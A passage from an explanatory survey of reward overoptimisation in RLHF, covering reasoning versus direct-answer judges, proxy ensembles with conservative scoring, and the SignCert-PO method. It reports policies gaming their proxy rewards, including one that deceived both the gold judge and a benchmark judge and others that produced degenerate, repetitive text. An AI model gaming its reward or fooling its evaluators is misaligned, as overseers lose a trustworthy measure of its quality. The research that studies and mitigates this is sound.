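| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

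Direct-answer judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, although they had lower static accuracy. In five of those seven, the interval lies entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only the choice of comparisons used to calculate the ratings. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, so nobody knows how much the results would change with another run.

A single snapshot is also a noisy measure. In a separate comparison, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, a change as large as the average lead in the table. Averaging the five best snapshots from each run reduces this noise. With that averaging, direct-answer judges still won in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 107 points.

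Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. Their ratings fell by an average of 130 points between the peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for direct-answer judges. In a separate set of ratings, where the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the gold judge's rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 502 at step 460. Over the same steps, the rating based on the reasoning judge's own choices rose, as is usual in overoptimisation.

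More training did not always make a reasoning judge more useful. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge after different amounts of GRPO. The version saved after 300 steps had a higher static accuracy than the one saved after 250 (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier version trained the better policy. Static accuracy is measured on stories written by people, so the last 50 steps could have improved the judge on those stories while making it less reliable on stories from a policy. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the comparison used fewer training prompts than the main experiment and the surviving plot shows fitted curves instead of the measured ratings.

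### Larger judges and larger policies

Larger direct-answer judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best snapshots had an average rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges also trained better policies as they grew to 8 billion parameters, where the rating was 1,488, but it fell to 1,437 at 14 billion.

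Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the results from all 16 combinations of policy, judge and format. For direct-answer judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119 points, respectively. The formula has six coefficients for 16 results, and the gold judge was used to choose the snapshots behind those results, so the close fit does not show that the formula is reliable at other sizes.

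The best way to divide parameters between policy and judge depended on whether the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. When the judge answered directly, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1,645, while the reverse arrangement scored 1,513. When the judge reasoned first, the pair with the larger judge did better, scoring 1,488 against 1,402. All these pairs have the same total number of parameters, but they don't use the same amount of compute, because a reasoning judge writes many more tokens per verdict.

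Policy size also affected when ratings peaked. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest rating at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may find the judge's errors sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy also reached a higher peak than the smaller ones, so a team that stopped training at the right time would still benefit from using it.

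In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because a larger policy may move further from its starting point in each training step. Raychev and colleagues can't check this with their KL figures, because earlier processing smoothed some of them and the records of that processing are incomplete.

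Larger policies kept doing better under direct-answer judges, and the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450. In another test with a direct-answer judge, weaker regularisation generally raised the gold judge's ratings. These runs may have ended before overoptimisation became serious, so they cannot show how much longer a direct-answer judge would have remained useful.

### Did the gold judge favour its own format?

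The direct-answer judges had supervised training and the reasoning judges had GRPO, so the difference in results could come from either the answer format or the training method. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final choice might teach a judge reasoning that works for Reddit stories but fails on stories from a policy. They did not test this. Training direct-answer judges with GRPO as well would have helped to separate the two effects.

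The gold judge also answered directly, so it may share errors with the direct-answer judges, which would make policies trained with those judges look better than they are. For example, fine-tuned judges could fall back on the original Qwen3 models' preferences when they read unfamiliar stories. If the gold judge and the direct-answer judges do this in the same way, they will agree with each other whether or not people would agree with them.

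To check the result, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the best snapshots from two settings, using 40 prompts for each. It preferred stories from the direct-answer side in 17 of 40 cases with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 overall (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%).

The gold judge's ratings imply a much larger advantage. Leads of 135 and 269 points correspond to about 27 and 33 wins in 40, or 60 in 80 overall. The second judge's choices do not measure human preference either, because it used different instructions, saw each pair in only one order and also answered directly. But the gap between 42 and 60 wins suggests that the size of the advantage depends heavily on which model is the judge.

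Stories with high ratings could also be repetitive. When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best direct-answer snapshot opened with the same line. They also repeated lines more often than stories from the reasoning side. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect that a policy begins nearly every story the same way, but readers who saw many of the stories would notice.

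*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking with a gold judge that does write out its reasoning. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored responses to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They trained direct-answer judges of up to 14 billion parameters and reasoning judges of up to 8 billion on those scores. This training greatly narrowed the difference between the two kinds in static agreement with the gold judge.

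The policies trained with the two kinds of judge differed far more. Direct-answer judges led to overoptimisation, while policies trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from the gold judge. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored well, but the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter direct-answer judge did not. Policies also got higher gold scores when their judges reasoned for longer.

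These reasoning judges had first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues at Meta found that GRPO was not enough without this step. Raychev and colleagues' judges had no reasoning to copy, because their gold judge wrote none. In both experiments, the gold judge preferred the policies trained by judges that worked the same way it did. The results could therefore reflect how closely a proxy imitates its gold judge more than whether reasoning makes judgements better.

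Reasoning judges also required a lot of computation. The Meta and Yale team used 32 processors to run a reasoning judge and another 32 to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had earned their high scores by deceiving the gold judge. The same kind of response also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. In its creative writing section, an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model from Google, and ranked above several newer models. The small judge had copied the gold judge so closely that responses which fooled one also fooled the other, so there was no drop in the gold reward to warn the researchers.

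## Several small proxies in place of one

A team that has only small proxies can train several and treat disagreement between their scores as a warning. A response that exploits a flaw in one proxy should score well with that proxy and badly with the others, but only to the extent that the proxies have different flaws.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to use an ensemble is to average its members' scores. Two more conservative rules are to take the lowest score, or to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average:

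mean − λ × variance.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four proxies score two answers. One is a decent, ordinary answer, and the other is an exploitative answer, a confident guess that one proxy badly overrates.

| Answer | Scores from the four proxies | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exploitative | 4.0, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

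The average favours the exploitative answer because one large error outweighs the other three scores. Both conservative rules favour the ordinary one.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula,

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a member's score and a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) gives the exact result if the scores are normally distributed. In the example they are not. With β at 1, the formula gives the exploitative answer 0.52, while the penalty pushes it below the lowest score that any member gave. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few proxies. With five, the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

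The scores also need a common zero point, which training on comparisons does not set. One proxy could score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than the others, and its score would never be the lowest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small training penalty on the square of r_A + r_B, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

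### Five proxies trained on noisy labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used open models to repeat the experiment of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Half of the comparison between methods used accurate labels. In the other half, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five proxies, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same data. Only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples differed.

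In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy when labels were accurate. When labels were noisy, the gain was up to about 75%, though the paper's abstract gives 70%. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging overoptimised when labels were noisy.

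Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, even in a run extended from 3,000 steps to 10,000. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward score, which depend on where the score's zero is set. The table compares final policies trained with an ensemble and with a single proxy of the same size, using noisy labels. It shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble policy's response higher.

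| Size of each proxy | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The benefit of using an ensemble did not shrink as the proxies grew, so ensembles apparently remove some errors that a larger network still makes. The 75% gain in gold reward for the 44-million-parameter proxies looks more modest when expressed as a win rate, which was 58%.

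The penalty seems to help by keeping the policy away from responses that only some members overrate. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by about 2.5 times when PPO optimised their average, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty.

With an ensemble, a team also does not have to pick one good proxy, a choice that test loss does not help with. Among the five proxies with 44 million parameters and accurate labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

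### Why a different pretraining helps more

Coste and colleagues' proxies all started from the same pretrained network. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 language models from scratch, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 proxies per task and size.

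On ordinary test pairs, the 25 proxies were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They disagreed much more about responses that best-of-n had selected. Two proxies with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant replies. A proxy's winners got higher scores from proxies with the same pretraining than from those with different pretraining, and larger proxies did not close this gap.

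Pretraining largely determines which distinctions a network can draw easily. If a pretrained network represents a careful summary and a vague one almost identically, every copy fine-tuned from it starts with that weakness. Changing the fine-tuning seed changes the last layer's starting weights and the order of the comparisons, but probably doesn't fix this. Networks pretrained with different seeds can have different weaknesses.

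The results fit this explanation. With proxies of 3 billion parameters each, best-of-n beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time using five separately pretrained proxies, 87.3% using five that shared pretraining, and 85.3% using a single proxy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's score fell for many single proxies and for many ensembles with shared pretraining. For ensembles with separate pretraining, it fell only when the members had 220 million parameters.

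The judge's scores may have been too high, because it was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on this data as the judge.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Even separate pretraining left some errors that every member shared. Eisenstein and colleagues found five of them in policies trained with 770-million-parameter proxies:

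- Assistant replies became lists. About 8% of replies in the preference data had this format, compared with about half after training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied longer passages from the posts.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which removed one way to be wrong.

In the preference data, people liked slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying. The proxies learned these weak preferences and all applied them in the same direction, far outside the range of the data.

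Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics for this. Suppose each of k proxies makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is its own. If the parts are independent,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k.

More members reduce the second part of the error but not the first, and the measure of disagreement does not contain c at all. If the errors of any two proxies have correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth

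k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent proxies. With ρ at 0.5, five proxies are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding proxies under optimisation. Afrin and Shihab show that, for normally distributed errors, an ensemble overrates the best-of-n winner by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. If n = 1,000 and each proxy's error has a standard deviation of 1, this limit is 3.7 for one proxy and 1.7 for five with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.9 for five proxies and 2.6 for an unlimited number.

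No analysis of the scores alone can identify an error that all the proxies share. If every proxy overrates padding by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if padding were really worth 2 points more. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as fresh human labels or a calculation that someone can check.

Limited capacity is likely to produce this kind of shared error, because proxies too small to tell a thorough answer from a padded one may all rely on length, whatever their seeds. The four proxies in the earlier example might then give a padded answer 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9. Taking the lowest score would still give 3.9, and a variance penalty would subtract almost nothing. Conservative scoring can push the policy towards such answers, because it lowers the reward for responses that only one proxy overrates but barely changes it for those that all of them overrate.

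Eisenstein and colleagues found that separate pretraining was enough to prevent a measured decline with the larger proxies, but not with the 220-million-parameter ones. This is consistent with a capacity limit but doesn't prove one, because the larger proxies were also closer in size to the judge and may have shared more of its errors.

### The same computation in one larger proxy

Running five proxies of 1 billion parameters takes as much computation and memory as running one of 5 billion, and fine-tuning them on the same data takes about as much computation. The ensemble saves computation in pretraining, because all five proxies can start as copies of one small pretrained network, while pretraining a network five times the size on the same amount of text takes five times the computation.

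Coste and colleagues rely on this saving when they argue for ensembles over larger proxies. It matters less to a team that can download pretrained networks in several sizes, as Coste and colleagues did. It also disappears if the team pretrains each member separately to make the members' errors more independent.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need fewer computing resources. Members can share one network and differ only in their output layers, or in small sets of added weights known as LoRA adapters. A team can also average the weights of several proxies into one. In an earlier comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, adapters protected better against overoptimisation than separate output layers did. Members that share more of their network probably also share more of its errors, which partly defeats the purpose of an ensemble.

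*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test at equal size. It compares policies trained with one proxy the same size as the policy to policies trained with three smaller proxies and a penalty when the proxies disagree. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's responses to reference responses.

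| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One proxy of the policy's size | Three smaller proxies | Size of each smaller proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 410 million |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 0.5 billion |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 1 billion |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 1.5 billion |
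| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 0.5 billion |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 1.5 billion |

The single proxy was better for summaries. The ensemble was better for general instructions, but mainly because the single proxy made the policy worse while the ensemble kept it near its starting level. Several of the ensemble figures come from one run, and the researchers used the ensembles only as a baseline for their own method.

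The proxies' small size does not fully explain the poor results on summaries. In a single run with three proxies of 1 billion parameters each, the Pythia 1B policy won only 5.9% of comparisons, a worse result than with one proxy of that size, despite three times the computation. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' findings, and nobody has tested which difference between the experiments explains the conflict.

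One published sample suggests that small proxies may have shared an error. Asked to summarise a teenager's post about letting a girl down gently, the policy trained with three smaller proxies wrote one relevant sentence, then "Help. Help help help" and further repetitions of the word. Stiennon and colleagues' small reward model similarly overrated summaries that ended by asking for advice. If all three proxies overrated such pleas, there was no disagreement between them to penalise.

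### Discounting updates that a small change would reverse

Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, leaves its single proxy unchanged and alters how the policy learns from the scores. Their training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares eight responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so it reinforces a bad response when the proxy's error gives that response a positive advantage.

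The method estimates how easily each sign could flip. The proxy's last layer multiplies a list of features h, which the rest of the network computes from the text, by a list of weights w. The advantage of response j is therefore w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the group's features. Changing the weights by a total distance of ε can shift this by at most ε‖h_j − h̄‖, so the smallest change that flips the sign is

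Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

Training then multiplies each advantage A_j by 1 − ε/Δ_j. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses each have an advantage of 0.6. A response at a distance of 2 from the group's average features has its advantage reduced to 0.4. At a distance of 12, the advantage becomes −0.6, so training makes that response less likely. The researchers set ε so that Δ_j is below ε for a chosen share of each batch, between 10% and 50%, which reverses the sign of those advantages.

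The tests used proxies and policies of equal size, from 1 to 3 billion parameters. For the Pythia 1B policy, the method raised the win rate on summaries from 21.0% with ordinary training to 60.0%. The gain was smaller for Pythia 2.8B (63.6% to 72.0%) and Qwen2.5 3B (89.9% to 91.2%), and Qwen2.5 1.5B did slightly worse (66.9% to 66.0%). On instructions, the two Qwen policies' win rates rose to 48.6% and 50.8%. The method beat the ensembles in all six settings and added almost no time per training step. A single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter proxy gave a win rate of 89.0%, compared with 87.3% without the method.

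SignCert-PO helped small proxies most, probably because they failed soonest. During ordinary training, the 1-billion-parameter proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50%, much faster than the 2.8-billion-parameter proxy's. With SignCert-PO, the smaller proxy's accuracy stayed near 60%.

Much of the gain for Pythia 1B came from avoiding a late collapse. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. A team that knew when to stop would have gained about 6 points from SignCert-PO, not 39. The method also still needs a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed under both kinds of training when the penalty was very weak. SignCert-PO did worse than ordinary training when the researchers overfitted the Pythia 1B proxy by training it on 2.3 million comparisons. It scored between 43% and 56%, depending on the threshold, compared with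 64.1% for ordinary training.

Most of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to responses that score close to the group's average, where the proxy's preference is weak. A version that used only the size of the advantage and ignored the features reached 54.3%. An exploit that the proxy scores far above the other responses can keep most of its weight.

Like the ensemble, SignCert-PO has difficulty when the reward model has too little capacity. It covers changes to the last layer only, so if a small network computes the same features for a thorough answer and a padded one, none of those changes can give them different scores. For the teenager's post, the policy trained with SignCert-PO wrote a far more coherent summary than the one trained with the ensemble, but the summary still ended with "Help!"
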